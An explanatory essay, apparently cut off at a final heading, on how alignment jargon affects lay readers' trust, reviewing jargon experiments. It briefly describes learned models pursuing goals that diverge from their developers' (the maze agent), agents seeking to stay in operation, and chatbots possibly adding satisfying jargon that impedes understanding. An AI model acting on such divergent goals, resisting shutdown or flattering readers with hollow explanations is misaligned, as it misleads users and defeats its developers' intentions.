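# Jargon in AI safety writing and how it affects credibility with outsiders

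## What jargon is and which judgments it can change

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. AI alignment is the part of it that deals with making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. People who write about alignment use their own terms, some coined and some borrowed from economics, philosophy and computer science. Terms such as mesa-optimizer, Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence let them refer to a whole argument in a word or two, but most other readers have never seen them. This matters because many alignment writers also want to convince outsiders that advanced AI is dangerous.

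Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced a good part of this vocabulary. A writer who has absorbed it could state one of their worries like this:

> A pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer may pursue its mesa-objective under distributional shift.

In plain words, the same worry runs roughly as follows:

> An AI system may learn a goal that only happens to match the one its developers trained it on, and may keep pursuing that goal when conditions change and the two no longer match.

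A stranger who reads the second sentence can dispute it at once, for instance by doubting that a trained system has goals at all, but can't do the same with the first. The stranger may judge the first sentence to be deep or empty, and its author to be an expert or someone who would rather impress than explain. Psychologists and communication researchers have asked lay readers to make similar judgments. Lay readers here are people without training in the subject of the text, though they may be experts in something else. The topics of the texts included self-driving cars, nutrition advice and candy that gives off light when crushed. None of the experiments described below varied alignment vocabulary, so applying their findings to alignment writing is an inference.

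### Who the alignment writers are

Many of the terms originated on or spread through LessWrong, a forum founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The network of writers around it is known as the rationalist community. Its members share an interest in probability theory and the psychology of biased thinking, and their shared vocabulary comes largely from "The Sequences", a long series of essays by Yudkowsky.

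Alignment writers overlap with the rationalists but are a distinct group. Many hold research jobs at AI companies, universities or non-profit institutes, and they publish papers as well as posts. In 2018 the LessWrong team launched a second site for them, the Alignment Forum, which its FAQ describes as a place for "researchers with shared technical and conceptual background". When the team revised the FAQ in 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post there without review. Everyone else had to submit work for approval or post on LessWrong, where a member might promote it to the Alignment Forum. *An Alignment Journal* announces a more conventional outlet, a philanthropically funded journal for the field. One of the journal's advisers, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, has a profile on both forums.

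Anyone can read both forums, so a post meant for a hundred colleagues can also reach someone who followed a link from a news story and has none of their shared background.

### One word, two kinds of reader

Jargon is specialised vocabulary that a group uses and that people outside the group rarely understand. The experimenters all use similar definitions. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) defines it as technical terms that belong to a particular context or purpose and rarely appear outside it, a definition taken from *Measuring Mumbo-Jumbo* (Sharon and Baram-Tsabari, 2014). Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, told participants that a text is "jargony" when it uses a specialist group's wording, which outsiders may never have seen or may struggle to follow. Some writers,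 including the philosopher Amanda Askell, use the word more narrowly.

Studies differ in how they turn the definition into test material. When Cruz and Lombrozo judged whether a participant's written explanation contained jargon, they looked for terms that a science textbook would be likely to use or define, and that are also uncommon in everyday language or unknown to many lay people. Some alignment terms might not meet the textbook criterion, because so much of the vocabulary appears in forum posts. Zimmermann and Jucks (2018), in *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums*, had an easier task because they worked in German, where nearly every everyday medical word has a Greek or Latin equivalent. They could replace "blood pressure-lowering" with "antihypertensive" without changing the meaning. Vocabulary was not quite the only difference between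 their jargon-heavy and plain posts, because the plain posts also split one complex sentence in two.

All these definitions make jargon a relation between a word and a group. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, put a number on that relation, using 12 million abstracts of scholarly articles. For a word *t* and a field *f* they compute

$$T_f(t) = \frac{\log\left(P(t \mid f)\,/\,P(t)\right)}{-\log P(t, f)}$$

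where P(t | f) is the probability of the word in abstracts from that field, P(t) is its probability in all the abstracts plus a large sample of Wikipedia, and P(t, f) is the joint probability of word and field. A score of 1 means that word and field go together perfectly, 0 means that the word is no more common in the field than elsewhere, and −1 means that the two never meet. The same word gets a different score in every field, which is what one would want. The score measures use, though, and a word that outsiders rarely use is not always one they fail to understand.

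Jargon is useful within the group that shares it. Sharon and Baram-Tsabari cite research that treats it as a mental tool scientists need, a set of symbols for holding an idea in mind and passing it on quickly. The pair of sentences about the mesa-optimizer shows this benefit. The plain version is more than twice as long, and it still omits part of the definition. A mesa-optimizer searches internally among possible outputs or plans, but the plain sentence mentions only a goal. A specialist who needs that distinction ten times in an article will use the term rather than explain it each time.

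A new user in the LessWrong thread *Is there a big dictionary somewhere with all your jargon* defended jargon as a barrier to newcomers. The user wrote that each word tends to encode a complex concept that may have its own prerequisites, and that a quick definition can leave people thinking they understand it when they don't. The user thought newcomers ought "to be a little intimidated by the jargon before they reply". This argument is reasonable for a discussion among people willing to do the reading, but it is weaker for a writer who wants something from readers who don't intend to join the discussion.

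Specialists also forget that their jargon is a barrier to outsiders. Sharon and Baram-Tsabari point to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how much other people know about what we know ourselves. A writer who has used "mesa-optimizer" every week for years may no longer notice that it needs explaining.

### What a newcomer can guess from a term

Some terms give a stranger more to go on than others, and alignment writing has at least four kinds.

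"Mesa-optimizer" is a coined word for a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it on. Newcomers may recognise "optimizer", but "mesa" will more likely remind them of a flat-topped hill than of the Greek word for "below" that its inventors intended.

"Goodhart's law", named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people or systems optimise for it. Readers new to the term can't work that out from the name, although the word "law" signals that there is something to look up.

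"Instrumental convergence" combines familiar words. It refers to the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation. Readers can partly work out the term's meaning if they know the philosophical sense of "instrumental", serving as a means to an end, but not if they take the word to refer to music.

"Alignment" is an everyday word with a special sense, and the hardest of the four to notice. People use it to describe wheels, paragraphs and political allies, but in AI writing it means that a system reliably pursues what people intend. Hubinger and colleagues divide it into "outer" alignment, between the training objective and the programmers' intentions, and "inner" alignment, between the goal a mesa-optimizer has learned and the training objective.

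*Spotting Jargon* (2025), a guide from COMPASS, which runs communication workshops for scientists, similarly distinguishes "classic" jargon, which outsiders do not recognise, from "sneaky" jargon, which they recognise but misunderstand. In its example, a scientist uses "positive feedback" to mean a process that amplifies change, but the audience takes it to mean praise. Sharon and Baram-Tsabari give the example "Plants fix carbon", which looks like a sentence for children. Lucy and colleagues can detect such words by scoring each sense separately. In computer security, "key" scores 0.179 as a word and 0.320 when they count only the sense typical of the field.

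The experiments mostly used jargon that readers notice, such as "acidogenesis", "antihypertensive", acronyms and the names of chemicals. They are therefore a better guide to how outsiders react to "mesa-optimizer" than to how they react to "alignment", which readers may misunderstand without noticing any difficulty.

### The judgments inside "credibility"

In ordinary speech, a credible text is one that people believe, by an author they trust. Researchers distinguish belief in the text from trust in its author, because one can change without the other.

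Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read. It differs from understanding, since someone who looks up every word may understand a text perfectly and still find it hard to read. Comprehensibility is how understandable the reader says the text is. Cruz and Lombrozo explain it to their participants in detail, asking them to consider whether they can tell essential from unimportant information and connect the statements with one another, but the answer is still the reader's own report. Tested understanding is measured with questions that have right answers, which experiments on jargon often don't include. Bullock and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they did not measure comprehension directly.

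Explanatory satisfaction is how satisfying a reader finds an explanation, whether or not the reader understood it. It is separate from belief, since a reader can find an explanation satisfying but not believe the claim, or believe a claim that came with no explanation. Studies that report on credibility may also have measured different things. Zimmermann and Jucks use "credibility" for the believability of the information, and their six questions about it include whether the reader would like to ask someone else. Cruz and Lombrozo treat the wish to consult an expert as a separate outcome, deference, and ask about truth on its own. Bullock and colleagues include a statement that the messages "were not very credible" in a scale of resistance to persuasion.

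The remaining judgments concern the author. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) presents a scale that divides trustworthiness into competence (which it labels "expertise"), integrity and benevolence. Aristotle made a similar division, holding that a persuasive speaker needs practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. To check that lay readers also make this division, Hendriks and colleagues had 237 people read an invented blog post by a scientist and rate him on pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings formed three clusters. Competence correlated at 0.51 with integrity and 0.37 with benevolence, so a reader could think the blogger able without thinking him well-meaning. Integrity and benevolence correlated more strongly, at 0.63, and were not perfectly separated, since "moral" fell under benevolence and "unselfish"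 under integrity.

Hendriks and colleagues designed the scale for online reading, where readers can't see the author's face or hear their tone of voice, and the author's affiliation may be hard to find. A LessWrong post that gives only a username is an extreme case. Without these cues, readers rely on the text, including its spelling and technical language.

| Outcome | What it captures | A way to measure it |
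| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing fluency | How easy the text feels | "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me" (Bullock and colleagues) |
| Comprehensibility | How understandable the reader says it is | "How comprehensible was this explanation?" (Cruz and Lombrozo) |
| Tested understanding | What the reader can do with it | A question with a right answer |
| Explanatory satisfaction | How satisfying the explanation seems | "How satisfying did you find this explanation?" (Cruz and Lombrozo) |
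| Belief in the claim | Whether the reader accepts it | A rating from "very untrue" to "very true" (Cruz and Lombrozo) |
| Competence | Whether the author knows the subject | Competent–incompetent (Hendriks and colleagues) |
| Integrity | Whether the author is honest | Honest–dishonest (Hendriks and colleagues) |
| Benevolence | Whether the author means well by others | Considerate–inconsiderate (Hendriks and colleagues) |

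One text can push these judgments in different directions. Suppose a reader asks why an AI system that behaved well in training might behave badly afterwards, and is told, "Because a mesa-optimizer can behave differently under distributional shift." This explanation is circular, since "distributional shift" just means that the system now faces conditions unlike those of its training. The reader might find the answer hard to read and barely comprehensible, yet fairly satisfying, because they assume that "mesa-optimizer" names the missing cause. They might also think the author is highly competent but doesn't much care whether anyone follows.

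A test would expose the gap. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. A researcher could ask the reader where the agent might go in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. A reader who understands the idea will see that it may head for the red objects, because reaching something red earned the same reward in training as reaching a door. The one-line answer about mesa-optimizers doesn't help the reader predict this, however satisfying it seemed. And if the researcher had asked only how credible the answer was, the reader would have had to combine the author's apparent skill and apparent indifference in a single rating.

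## The Ohio State experiments: jargon lowers interest and raises resistance

Readers who meet an unknown word lose part of the meaning and also notice that they are struggling. Bullock and colleagues at Ohio State University set out to show that the struggle does harm beyond the lost meaning. They drew on research into metacognition (people's thoughts and feelings about their own thinking). According to that research, people who struggle with a text tend to blame the subject for the unpleasant feeling, and so judge it unfamiliar, doubtful or unsafe.

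The group recruited 650 American adults, aged 18 to 80, from an online panel. Everyone read three short paragraphs, one each on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Each paragraph had one sentence of context, one on how the technology works and one on its possible risks. About half the participants read versions with ten jargon terms per paragraph, and the rest read versions that replaced those terms with plain synonyms or short explanations.

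In the example from the university's press release, Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), a surgical robot works because of "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction" in the jargon version and "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky" in the plain one. The plain version drops "AI", a term many readers have opinions about. In another example, from Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests* (2020), tissue printing is "one of the most exciting innovations in MedTech" with jargon but only "an exciting innovation in health technology" without it. The versions in the experiment therefore differed slightly in content as well as vocabulary.

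After each paragraph, participants rated how easy it was to read on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is substantial for a change of wording. The jargon group's average was still above the midpoint of the scale, so most of these readers probably found the paragraphs harder to read but not impossible.

### Definitions that readers did not open

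Half the participants could also move the mouse over an underlined jargon term to see a definition, taken from the wording of the plain version. The definitions made no detectable difference to fluency (p = 0.54) or to the effect of jargon (p = 0.68 for the interaction). Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, drew a strong conclusion in the press release: "You can tell them what the terms mean, but it doesn't matter."

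In an interview for Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (2020), Shulman said that participants who could have seen the definitions "chose not to". So the experiment shows that offering definitions didn't help, but it doesn't show whether reading them would have.

Bullock and colleagues included the definitions to keep comprehension equal across the groups, so that any remaining effect of jargon would come from the feeling of difficulty. But if readers didn't open the definition boxes, some of them may not have understood the text, and the researchers couldn't tell because they didn't test comprehension.

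An alignment writer's glossary link for "mesa-optimizer" is much like the mouseover box, and outsiders may ignore it in the same way. If the writer explains the term within the sentence, readers don't have to click anything. The Ohio State study did not test explanations of that kind, so its result is no reason to avoid them.

### From difficulty to resistance

After the last paragraph, participants answered eight questions about what psychologists call motivated resistance to persuasion, a combination of counterarguing (thinking up objections) and reactance (bristling at a message that seems pushy). One question was whether the messages "tried to pressure me to think a certain way". Participants also rated how dangerous the technologies were and how much they supported adopting them.

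For these three outcomes, Bullock and colleagues report indirect effects. An indirect effect is an estimate of how much one thing changes another by way of something in between. Plain wording raised fluency by 0.70 points, and each extra point of fluency went with 0.29 points less resistance. Multiplying the two steps gives

$$0.70 \times (-0.29) \approx -0.20$$

The published figure is −0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to −0.15. By making the text easier to read, then, plain wording would lower resistance by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. For perceived risk and support, the researchers added a third step, from resistance to the outcome:

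$$\text{risk: } 0.73 \times (-0.30) \times 0.51 \approx -0.11$$

$$\text{support: } 0.70 \times (-0.31) \times (-0.39) \approx 0.08$$

Both intervals exclude zero, though the effect of jargon through fluency and resistance is only about a tenth of a point. The researchers call these effects large because their models explain about 20% of the variation in risk and support, but that percentage covers everything in the models, including how resistant each person was.

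An indirect effect is also weaker evidence than a difference between groups. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so if one group had been more resistant on average, the wording would be the likely cause. But they did not assign fluency or resistance. People who follow technology news may find all three paragraphs easy to read and also like self-driving cars, which would link fluency to support regardless of how the wording affected them.

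The order of the questions makes the risk estimate even less reliable. Participants rated risk after each paragraph but resistance only at the end, so the model treats a later answer as the cause of earlier ones. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the links are causal without measurements spread over time.

Jargon can have an indirect effect on an outcome even when the groups don't differ on it, because jargon may also push that outcome the other way by another route. Bullock and colleagues give group averages for fluency but not for resistance, risk or support. Ohio State University went beyond the published analysis when it said in a news item about the paper that jargon readers saw more risk and gave less support than other readers.

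### Readers who decide that science is not for them

The same 650 people also answered questions about themselves, and Shulman, Graham Dixon and colleagues analysed their answers in a second paper, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020). The two papers report different outcomes from one experiment, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

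Jargon made participants identify less with the science community, which in turn lowered their interest in science and their sense of having understood. According to Ohio State News, participants who read jargon also felt less informed about science and less qualified to discuss it. Shulman thinks difficult words signal to readers "that they don't belong".

Reading three paragraphs changed how much interest in science participants reported, although researchers usually treat that interest as a fairly stable trait, as Shulman told Social Science Space. She added that the change held "at least in the short-term". Participants answered within minutes of reading, so the effect might be gone by the next day, or it might build up in someone who reads such texts every week.

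The LessWrong user who wanted jargon to intimidate newcomers presumably hoped they would go away and read more. The Ohio State participants could see definitions by moving their mouse but didn't, and jargon made them less interested. However, they were paid to take a survey and hadn't sought out a forum, and someone who already cares about AI risk may be more persistent.

Bullock later took part in an experiment on workplace jargon. According to the University of Florida's *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds*, employees who struggled with the jargon were less likely to ask for information or share it. Older workers found the jargon harder but were more likely to intend to ask what it meant, so difficulty doesn't always make people less willing to ask.

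### How far the result carries

Ten terms in three sentences is very dense. The sentence about a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer under distributional shift is about as dense, but an article for the public that uses two or three alignment terms over several pages is far less so. Bullock and colleagues compared only ten terms with none, so we can't tell from their data how much harm a single term does.

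The paragraphs also came without an author, a publisher or pictures. Readers of alignment writing often know that the author works at an AI company, or that a friend recommended the post, and this may change how they react to difficult words. The sample was not representative of the US population either.

In later experiments, the effects of jargon changed with the topic, the kind of jargon and the speaker. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, tested whether people mind jargon less when a subject is urgent. They reasoned that motivated readers attend to the substance of a message, while unmotivated readers go by its style. Between 24 March and 4 April 2020, early in the American lockdowns, 393 people read about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy. The main text was 105 words long, and the jargon version contained 20 technical terms.

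Jargon lowered fluency by 0.74 points for the policy text and 0.47 for the flood text, but made no detectable difference for the COVID-19 text. Urgency is one possible explanation, but the researchers note that people may also have already learned the COVID-19 terms from the news. The experiment used only one set of messages per topic, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The same group ran a larger version in May, October and December 2020, with 1,830 participants. *The Interplay of Jargon, Motivation, and Fatigue While Processing COVID-19 Crisis Communication* (Riggs, Bullock and Shulman, 2021) found that this time jargon did make the COVID-19 text harder to read, by 0.25 points, compared with 0.57 for the policy text. About a quarter of participants failed an attention check, which asked how often in the past year they had suffered a fatal heart attack while watching television.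 How the indirect effects changed over the year depended on how the researchers handled these participants.

If urgency does offset the effects of jargon, it helps alignment writers mainly with readers who are already worried. Writers trying to convince people that AI is an urgent problem can't assume they already feel that urgency.

The 2020 study also includes an example of jargon working by two routes at once. The table shows how jargon changed each outcome through fluency and directly. The direct effect is what remains after the model accounts for fluency. All figures are points on seven-point scales.

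| Outcome | Direct effect, all topics | Through fluency, policy | Through fluency, flood | Through fluency, COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to persuasion | −0.29 | +0.41 | +0.26 | −0.06 |
| Credibility of the message | +0.35 | −0.22 | −0.16 | +0.05 |
| Perceived risk to society | +0.33 | −0.14 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Perceived personal severity | +0.01 | +0.29 | +0.17 | −0.05 |

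Jargon made the policy text harder to read, which lowered its credibility by 0.22, but it also raised credibility directly by 0.35. These estimates add up to a slight overall increase of 0.13. The sum is rough because it has no margin of error and the model assumes the same direct effect for every topic. Still, Shulman and Bullock base their advice to avoid jargon outside a crisis only on the indirect effects, while the direct effects of jargon were higher credibility and lower resistance.

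Some of this may be because jargon makes writers look like experts. Zimmermann and Jucks found that experts seem more competent when they use more jargon, and Rogers and Shulman (2025) point out in *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* that jargon can make a weak explanation more satisfying. Results from outside Ohio State also suggest that text can be harder to read without being less credible. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon. They report that fluency explained part of the credibility ratings, but that jargon did not lower credibility.

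Some technical words may hardly slow readers down. In 2024 Ohio State researchers had 209 people read a news story about a lung cancer drug, with or without terms of scientific method such as "random assignment" and "ecological validity". Fluency didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers suggest that people know many such words from school, but concede that the test may have been too weak. Liberals found the jargon version harder and conservatives did not, though this difference only just reached significance. Few people learn terms like "instrumental convergence" at school, so the result is weak evidence that alignment jargon is harmless.

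The effect of jargon also depends on the speaker. Dayton and Dragojevic (2024), in *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication*, played Americans a science talk by a speaker with either a standard American or a Hispanic accent. Jargon made both speakers harder to follow, especially the one with the Hispanic accent. But it reduced the credibility of the speaker and the message, and listeners' intention to find out more, only when the accent was Hispanic. The same alignment term might likewise do little harm to a writer readers already accept and more to one they don't, though none of these experiments tested that on written text.

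### What this could mean for warnings about AI

Most writers on AI risk want readers to see more danger and to accept the argument for it. Bullock and colleagues estimate that jargon makes a technology seem riskier and makes readers more resistant to the message. If both effects carried over to AI, a jargon-heavy post about alignment might leave readers more uneasy about AI but less willing to believe the author's reasons or support the author's policy. This is an inference from small indirect effects on other topics.

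The effect on perceived risk might even reverse for warnings. The Ohio State paragraphs mentioned risks, but they also presented the technologies as useful and sometimes exciting. If readers argue with a text, they should think worse of a technology it favours but take a danger it warns about less seriously. The emergency texts were closer to warnings, and jargon lowered their readers' perceived risk to society through fluency, clearly for the policy text and only marginally for the flood text. Riggs and colleagues were surprised to find an effect in the same direction in their larger sample. On this account, jargon turns readers against whatever a message urges, so it would make a warning about AI less persuasive.

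A rival account is that difficulty itself feels dangerous. Song and Schwarz, in *If it's difficult to pronounce, it must be risky* (2009), found that people rated invented food additives as more harmful when the names were hard to pronounce. Perceived personal severity in the emergency studies fits this account better, since jargon raised it by making the text harder to process. But Bahník and Vranka tried new names in *If It’s Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (2017), and the effect did not generalise. If the account is right anyway, hard words in an alignment text would make readers somewhat more alarmed, regardless of its argument.

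A researcher could test the two accounts against each other with an existing study design. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people's views on AI before and after they read a packet. Four of the packets described either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, in human-like or neutral terms. A fifth contained articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. The researcher could give one group the fifth packet in alignment vocabulary and another group the same packet in plain words. Comparing the groups would show whether jargon makes people more afraid of AI or more doubtful of the warning.

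## The Princeton and Lisbon experiments: jargon makes weak explanations more satisfying

Cognitive psychologists have repeatedly found that readers like jargon, although communication researchers have found that it puts readers off. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes one well-known example, the "seductive allure" of neuroscience. In the original experiment, participants judged explanations of psychological phenomena. Some were good and some were circular, meaning that they only restated what they were supposed to explain. Some also contained neuroscience terms that added nothing to the reasoning. People without advanced training preferred the explanations with neuroscience terms.

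Francisco Cruz of the University of Lisbon and Tania Lombrozo of Princeton University suspected that the psychologists and communication researchers disagreed because they had tested different things. The psychologists had mostly added jargon to weak explanations and asked how satisfying they were, while the communication researchers had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were. Cruz and Lombrozo varied these factors in nine experiments with 6,698 people. They preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for the result it gives.

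### Explaining why candy sparks

In Study 1A, 737 people each read three short circular explanations. The topics were hard candy that gives off light when crushed, "wine diamonds" (crystals that form in wine), and a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. Each person read one explanation in plain words, one with jargon added, and one with jargon in place of plain words, with topics randomly assigned to versions.

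The plain explanation for the candy's light was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." The added-jargon version still mentioned the crushed candy, but it added the phrase "charged leptons collide" and described the light as taking "the form of electromagnetic waves". The replacement version didn't mention the candy: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released."

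Leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron, and visible light is one kind of electromagnetic wave. So the jargon contains a hint that particles are involved, but it doesn't explain why crushing candy makes them collide or why the collision makes light.

Study 1B repeated the experiment with "minimal" explanations, which gave part of a mechanism, and Study 1C with complete ones. In the complete explanation of the candy, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges, and something absorbs the released energy and emits it as visible light.

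The table shows the estimated average rating of each plain version on a seven-point scale and how much jargon changed the rating. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from chance.

| Explanation | Satisfaction: plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing | Comprehensibility: plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular (1A) | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
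| Minimal (1B) | 3.91 | −0.02* | −0.31 | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete (1C) | 4.40 | −0.08* | −0.39 | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular. The benefit disappeared when the explanation included even a partial mechanism, so a writer who has partly explained something gains nothing by adding technical terms. Jargon also made explanations less comprehensible in every case except one, where it was added to a circular explanation without replacing any plain words.

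Participants in these three studies sometimes rated the jargon versions as more satisfying, but never as more comprehensible, and sometimes as less comprehensible. The two outcomes are easy to mix up, and *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025), in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reported that jargon can make an explanation seem more understandable at first glance.

Jargon made the circular explanations more satisfying, but they still scored only about 3.5, which is below the midpoint of the scale and almost a point below the complete explanations without jargon. Different people rated the circular and complete explanations, but the researchers recruited them in the same way within a few weeks, so the comparison is reasonable.

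Length might explain part of the result. The circular explanations with added jargon had 20 to 22 words, compared with 10 to 15 for the plain ones, and Weisberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred longer explanations. But the replacement versions were as short as the plain ones and still scored 0.40 points higher, so length can't explain the whole effect.

### An unknown word in the place of a reason

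According to Cruz and Lombrozo, lay readers can see that "because candy is crushed" leaves something out. When the explanation also contains an unfamiliar scientific term, they assume the term supplies whatever was missing. A jargon version of the candle explanation mentions "base excision repair", one way cells mend damaged DNA. Readers who have never heard of it may assume it links the candle to the tumour, and feel that the explanation is complete.

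Study 2A tested this account with 1,014 people across five topics. Participants read either two circular explanations or two complete ones, and one of the two had added jargon. They then rated how much each explanation was "missing some of the information you would need for a complete explanation". Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.80 points and made readers report fewer gaps. Adding it to complete explanations barely changed satisfaction (−0.04 points) and had a weaker effect on reported gaps.

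For the circular explanations, the researchers estimated that 0.48 points of the rise in satisfaction came through the perceived gaps and 0.37 points did not. These estimates have the same weakness as the Ohio State ones, because the researchers did not randomly assign the perceived gaps. Participants also answered both questions on one page, and someone who simply liked an explanation might have rated it well on both.

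Jargon may satisfy readers partly by making the author look like an expert, but this simpler account can't explain the whole pattern. Participants did think the source more expert when the text contained jargon, but they thought so for complete explanations too, and jargon made those no more satisfying. The complete explanations had room to improve, since even the plain ones in Study 1C averaged only 4.40 out of 7. These results don't rule out a role for expertise, because jargon raised perceived expertise more for the circular explanations than for the complete ones.

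Cruz and Lombrozo designed Study 2B to rule out the possibility that some readers knew the jargon and learned something from it. They scrambled the letters of the terms, so that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis", and searched online to make sure that the new words meant nothing. The 509 participants still found circular explanations more satisfying, and less full of gaps, with these words than without them.

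Study 2C moved the invented words to mock posts on X, formerly Twitter, complete with usernames and numbers of likes. The candy post, as Horizons quotes it, explained that "when candy plotens are crushed, this can result in visible light". The researchers also dropped the question about whether the text was "jargony", which might have drawn attention to the jargon in the earlier studies. The 1,012 participants first saw two other posts to get used to the format, and then rated a third, which either did or did not contain an invented word. Jargon lowered the perceived gaps by 0.44 points, and each extra point of perceived gaps went with 0.65 points less satisfaction:

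$$(-0.44) \times (-0.65) \approx 0.29$$

The direct effect that remained was zero, so the model attributes the whole rise in satisfaction to the gaps.

The effect got smaller across the experiments, though. Real terms raised satisfaction by 0.80 points in Study 2A, scrambled terms raised it by about 0.42 in Study 2B (adding the direct and indirect effects), and jargon in the social media posts raised it by 0.29. Readers may have got something from the real terms, if only because they recognised them as real. The posts also contained less jargon, and each participant rated only one, so they had no other rating to compare it with. The effect of a single unknown term in a social media post is probably closer to 0.29 than to 0.80.

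A label alone can have a similar effect. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, studied answers that explain something by naming its category, such as saying that a man can't sleep because he has insomnia. Participants in Russia and Chile found such answers more satisfying than open tautologies but less satisfying than proper explanations. Those who could identify the label's correct definition were not detectably less satisfied than the others, but the test could have detected only a large difference. It is therefore unclear whether knowing the definition protects readers from a circular explanation.

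### When readers have to use the explanation

In Study 3A, Cruz and Lombrozo tried to draw readers' attention to gaps in the explanations. They had 1,026 people rate an explanation, spend at least 30 seconds on a question that only the complete explanations answered, and then rate the explanation again. For the candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. The published estimates imply that jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.96 points before the question and 0.55 afterwards.

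In Study 3B, 512 people read circular explanations of four topics and then wrote their own. Satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points after the writing task, while satisfaction with the plain versions rose by 0.13. Tedium probably doesn't explain the fall, because it should have lowered both ratings. These two experiments are better evidence for the gap-filling account than the statistical models are, because the researchers intervened to expose the gaps. But in both experiments, about half of jargon's advantage remained after the gaps were exposed.

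The researchers also looked at what people wrote, leaving out anyone who had copied an answer, refused to give one or mentioned the text they had read. Only 22.3% of the explanations written after reading a text with jargon contained any of that jargon. In Study 4, a new group of 421 participants rated the explanations without seeing the original texts. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read plain text, but those that dropped it did not score reliably higher. Nobody was assigned to keep the jargon, so the people who did may simply have been better writers.

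People underrated their own explanations whichever version they had read, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that reading jargon would make people overrate them. The clearer problem was that people who later dropped the jargon were poor at predicting how others would rate their explanations. Their guesses before writing were unrelated to the ratings they got (a correlation of 0.06), and their guesses after writing were only slightly better (0.16).

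If alignment terms have the same effect, an argument that satisfied a reader because of a term may lose its appeal when that reader repeats it to a friend. The friend would probably hear it without the term and could more easily notice a missing step.

### Whether the satisfied readers are making a mistake

Cruz and Lombrozo say that jargon inflated readers' ratings of circular explanations, but they don't conclude that the readers were irrational. Everyone relies on other people for most of what they know about science. A reader who doesn't know what base excision repair is can sensibly assume that biologists do, and treat the term as a placeholder for their knowledge. The reader is satisfied that somebody understands the matter, without claiming to understand it themselves.

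The ratings in Studies 1A to 1C fit this reading, because jargon made participants more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. The researchers now call this deference arguably beneficial, since lay readers are poorly equipped to check scientific explanations alone. Cruz and Lombrozo (2024) had presented the same three experiments at a conference a year earlier, in *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, and listed deference among the detrimental effects. Either label can be right, since deference may suit a writer who wants the public to trust AI researchers but not one who wants the public to weigh the argument for itself.

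Meyer and Keil, in *Circular but Suggestive*, defend the readers on different grounds. They argue that a circular explanation can be informative if it uses terms from a lower level of description, because those terms suggest where the real explanation lies. On this view, readers are right to feel they have gained some insight. "Charged leptons" points in the right direction, for example, because the light from crushed candy involves static electricity.

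This defence is weaker for "plotens". The word suggests that candy contains a component that gives off light. No such component exists, but participants couldn't have known that. Cruz and Lombrozo concede that their results probably depend on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant. That assumption serves readers well only when writers deserve that trust. According to Horizons, Lombrozo doesn't want lay people to distrust a text just because it contains jargon, which she thinks is often a good cue to expertise.

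The researchers worry more about explanations from chatbots, which they connect to the alignment problem. A language model could learn from its training data that people like explanations with jargon and add jargon by default, even though people who want to understand something may be better off without it. This is speculation, because none of the nine experiments used explanations written by a model.

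In a comment on the paper in *Nature*, Rogers and Shulman describe a familiar dilemma for scientists writing for lay readers: technical language reflects "precision and authority", but simpler language is clearer. Shulman was one of the Ohio State researchers, so the comment also brings together the two lines of research that Cruz and Lombrozo set out to reconcile. In the experiments, the only benefit of adding jargon to a complete explanation was that the writer seemed more expert, so the dilemma is smaller than it sounds for writers who can explain something completely.

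### A prediction for one alignment term

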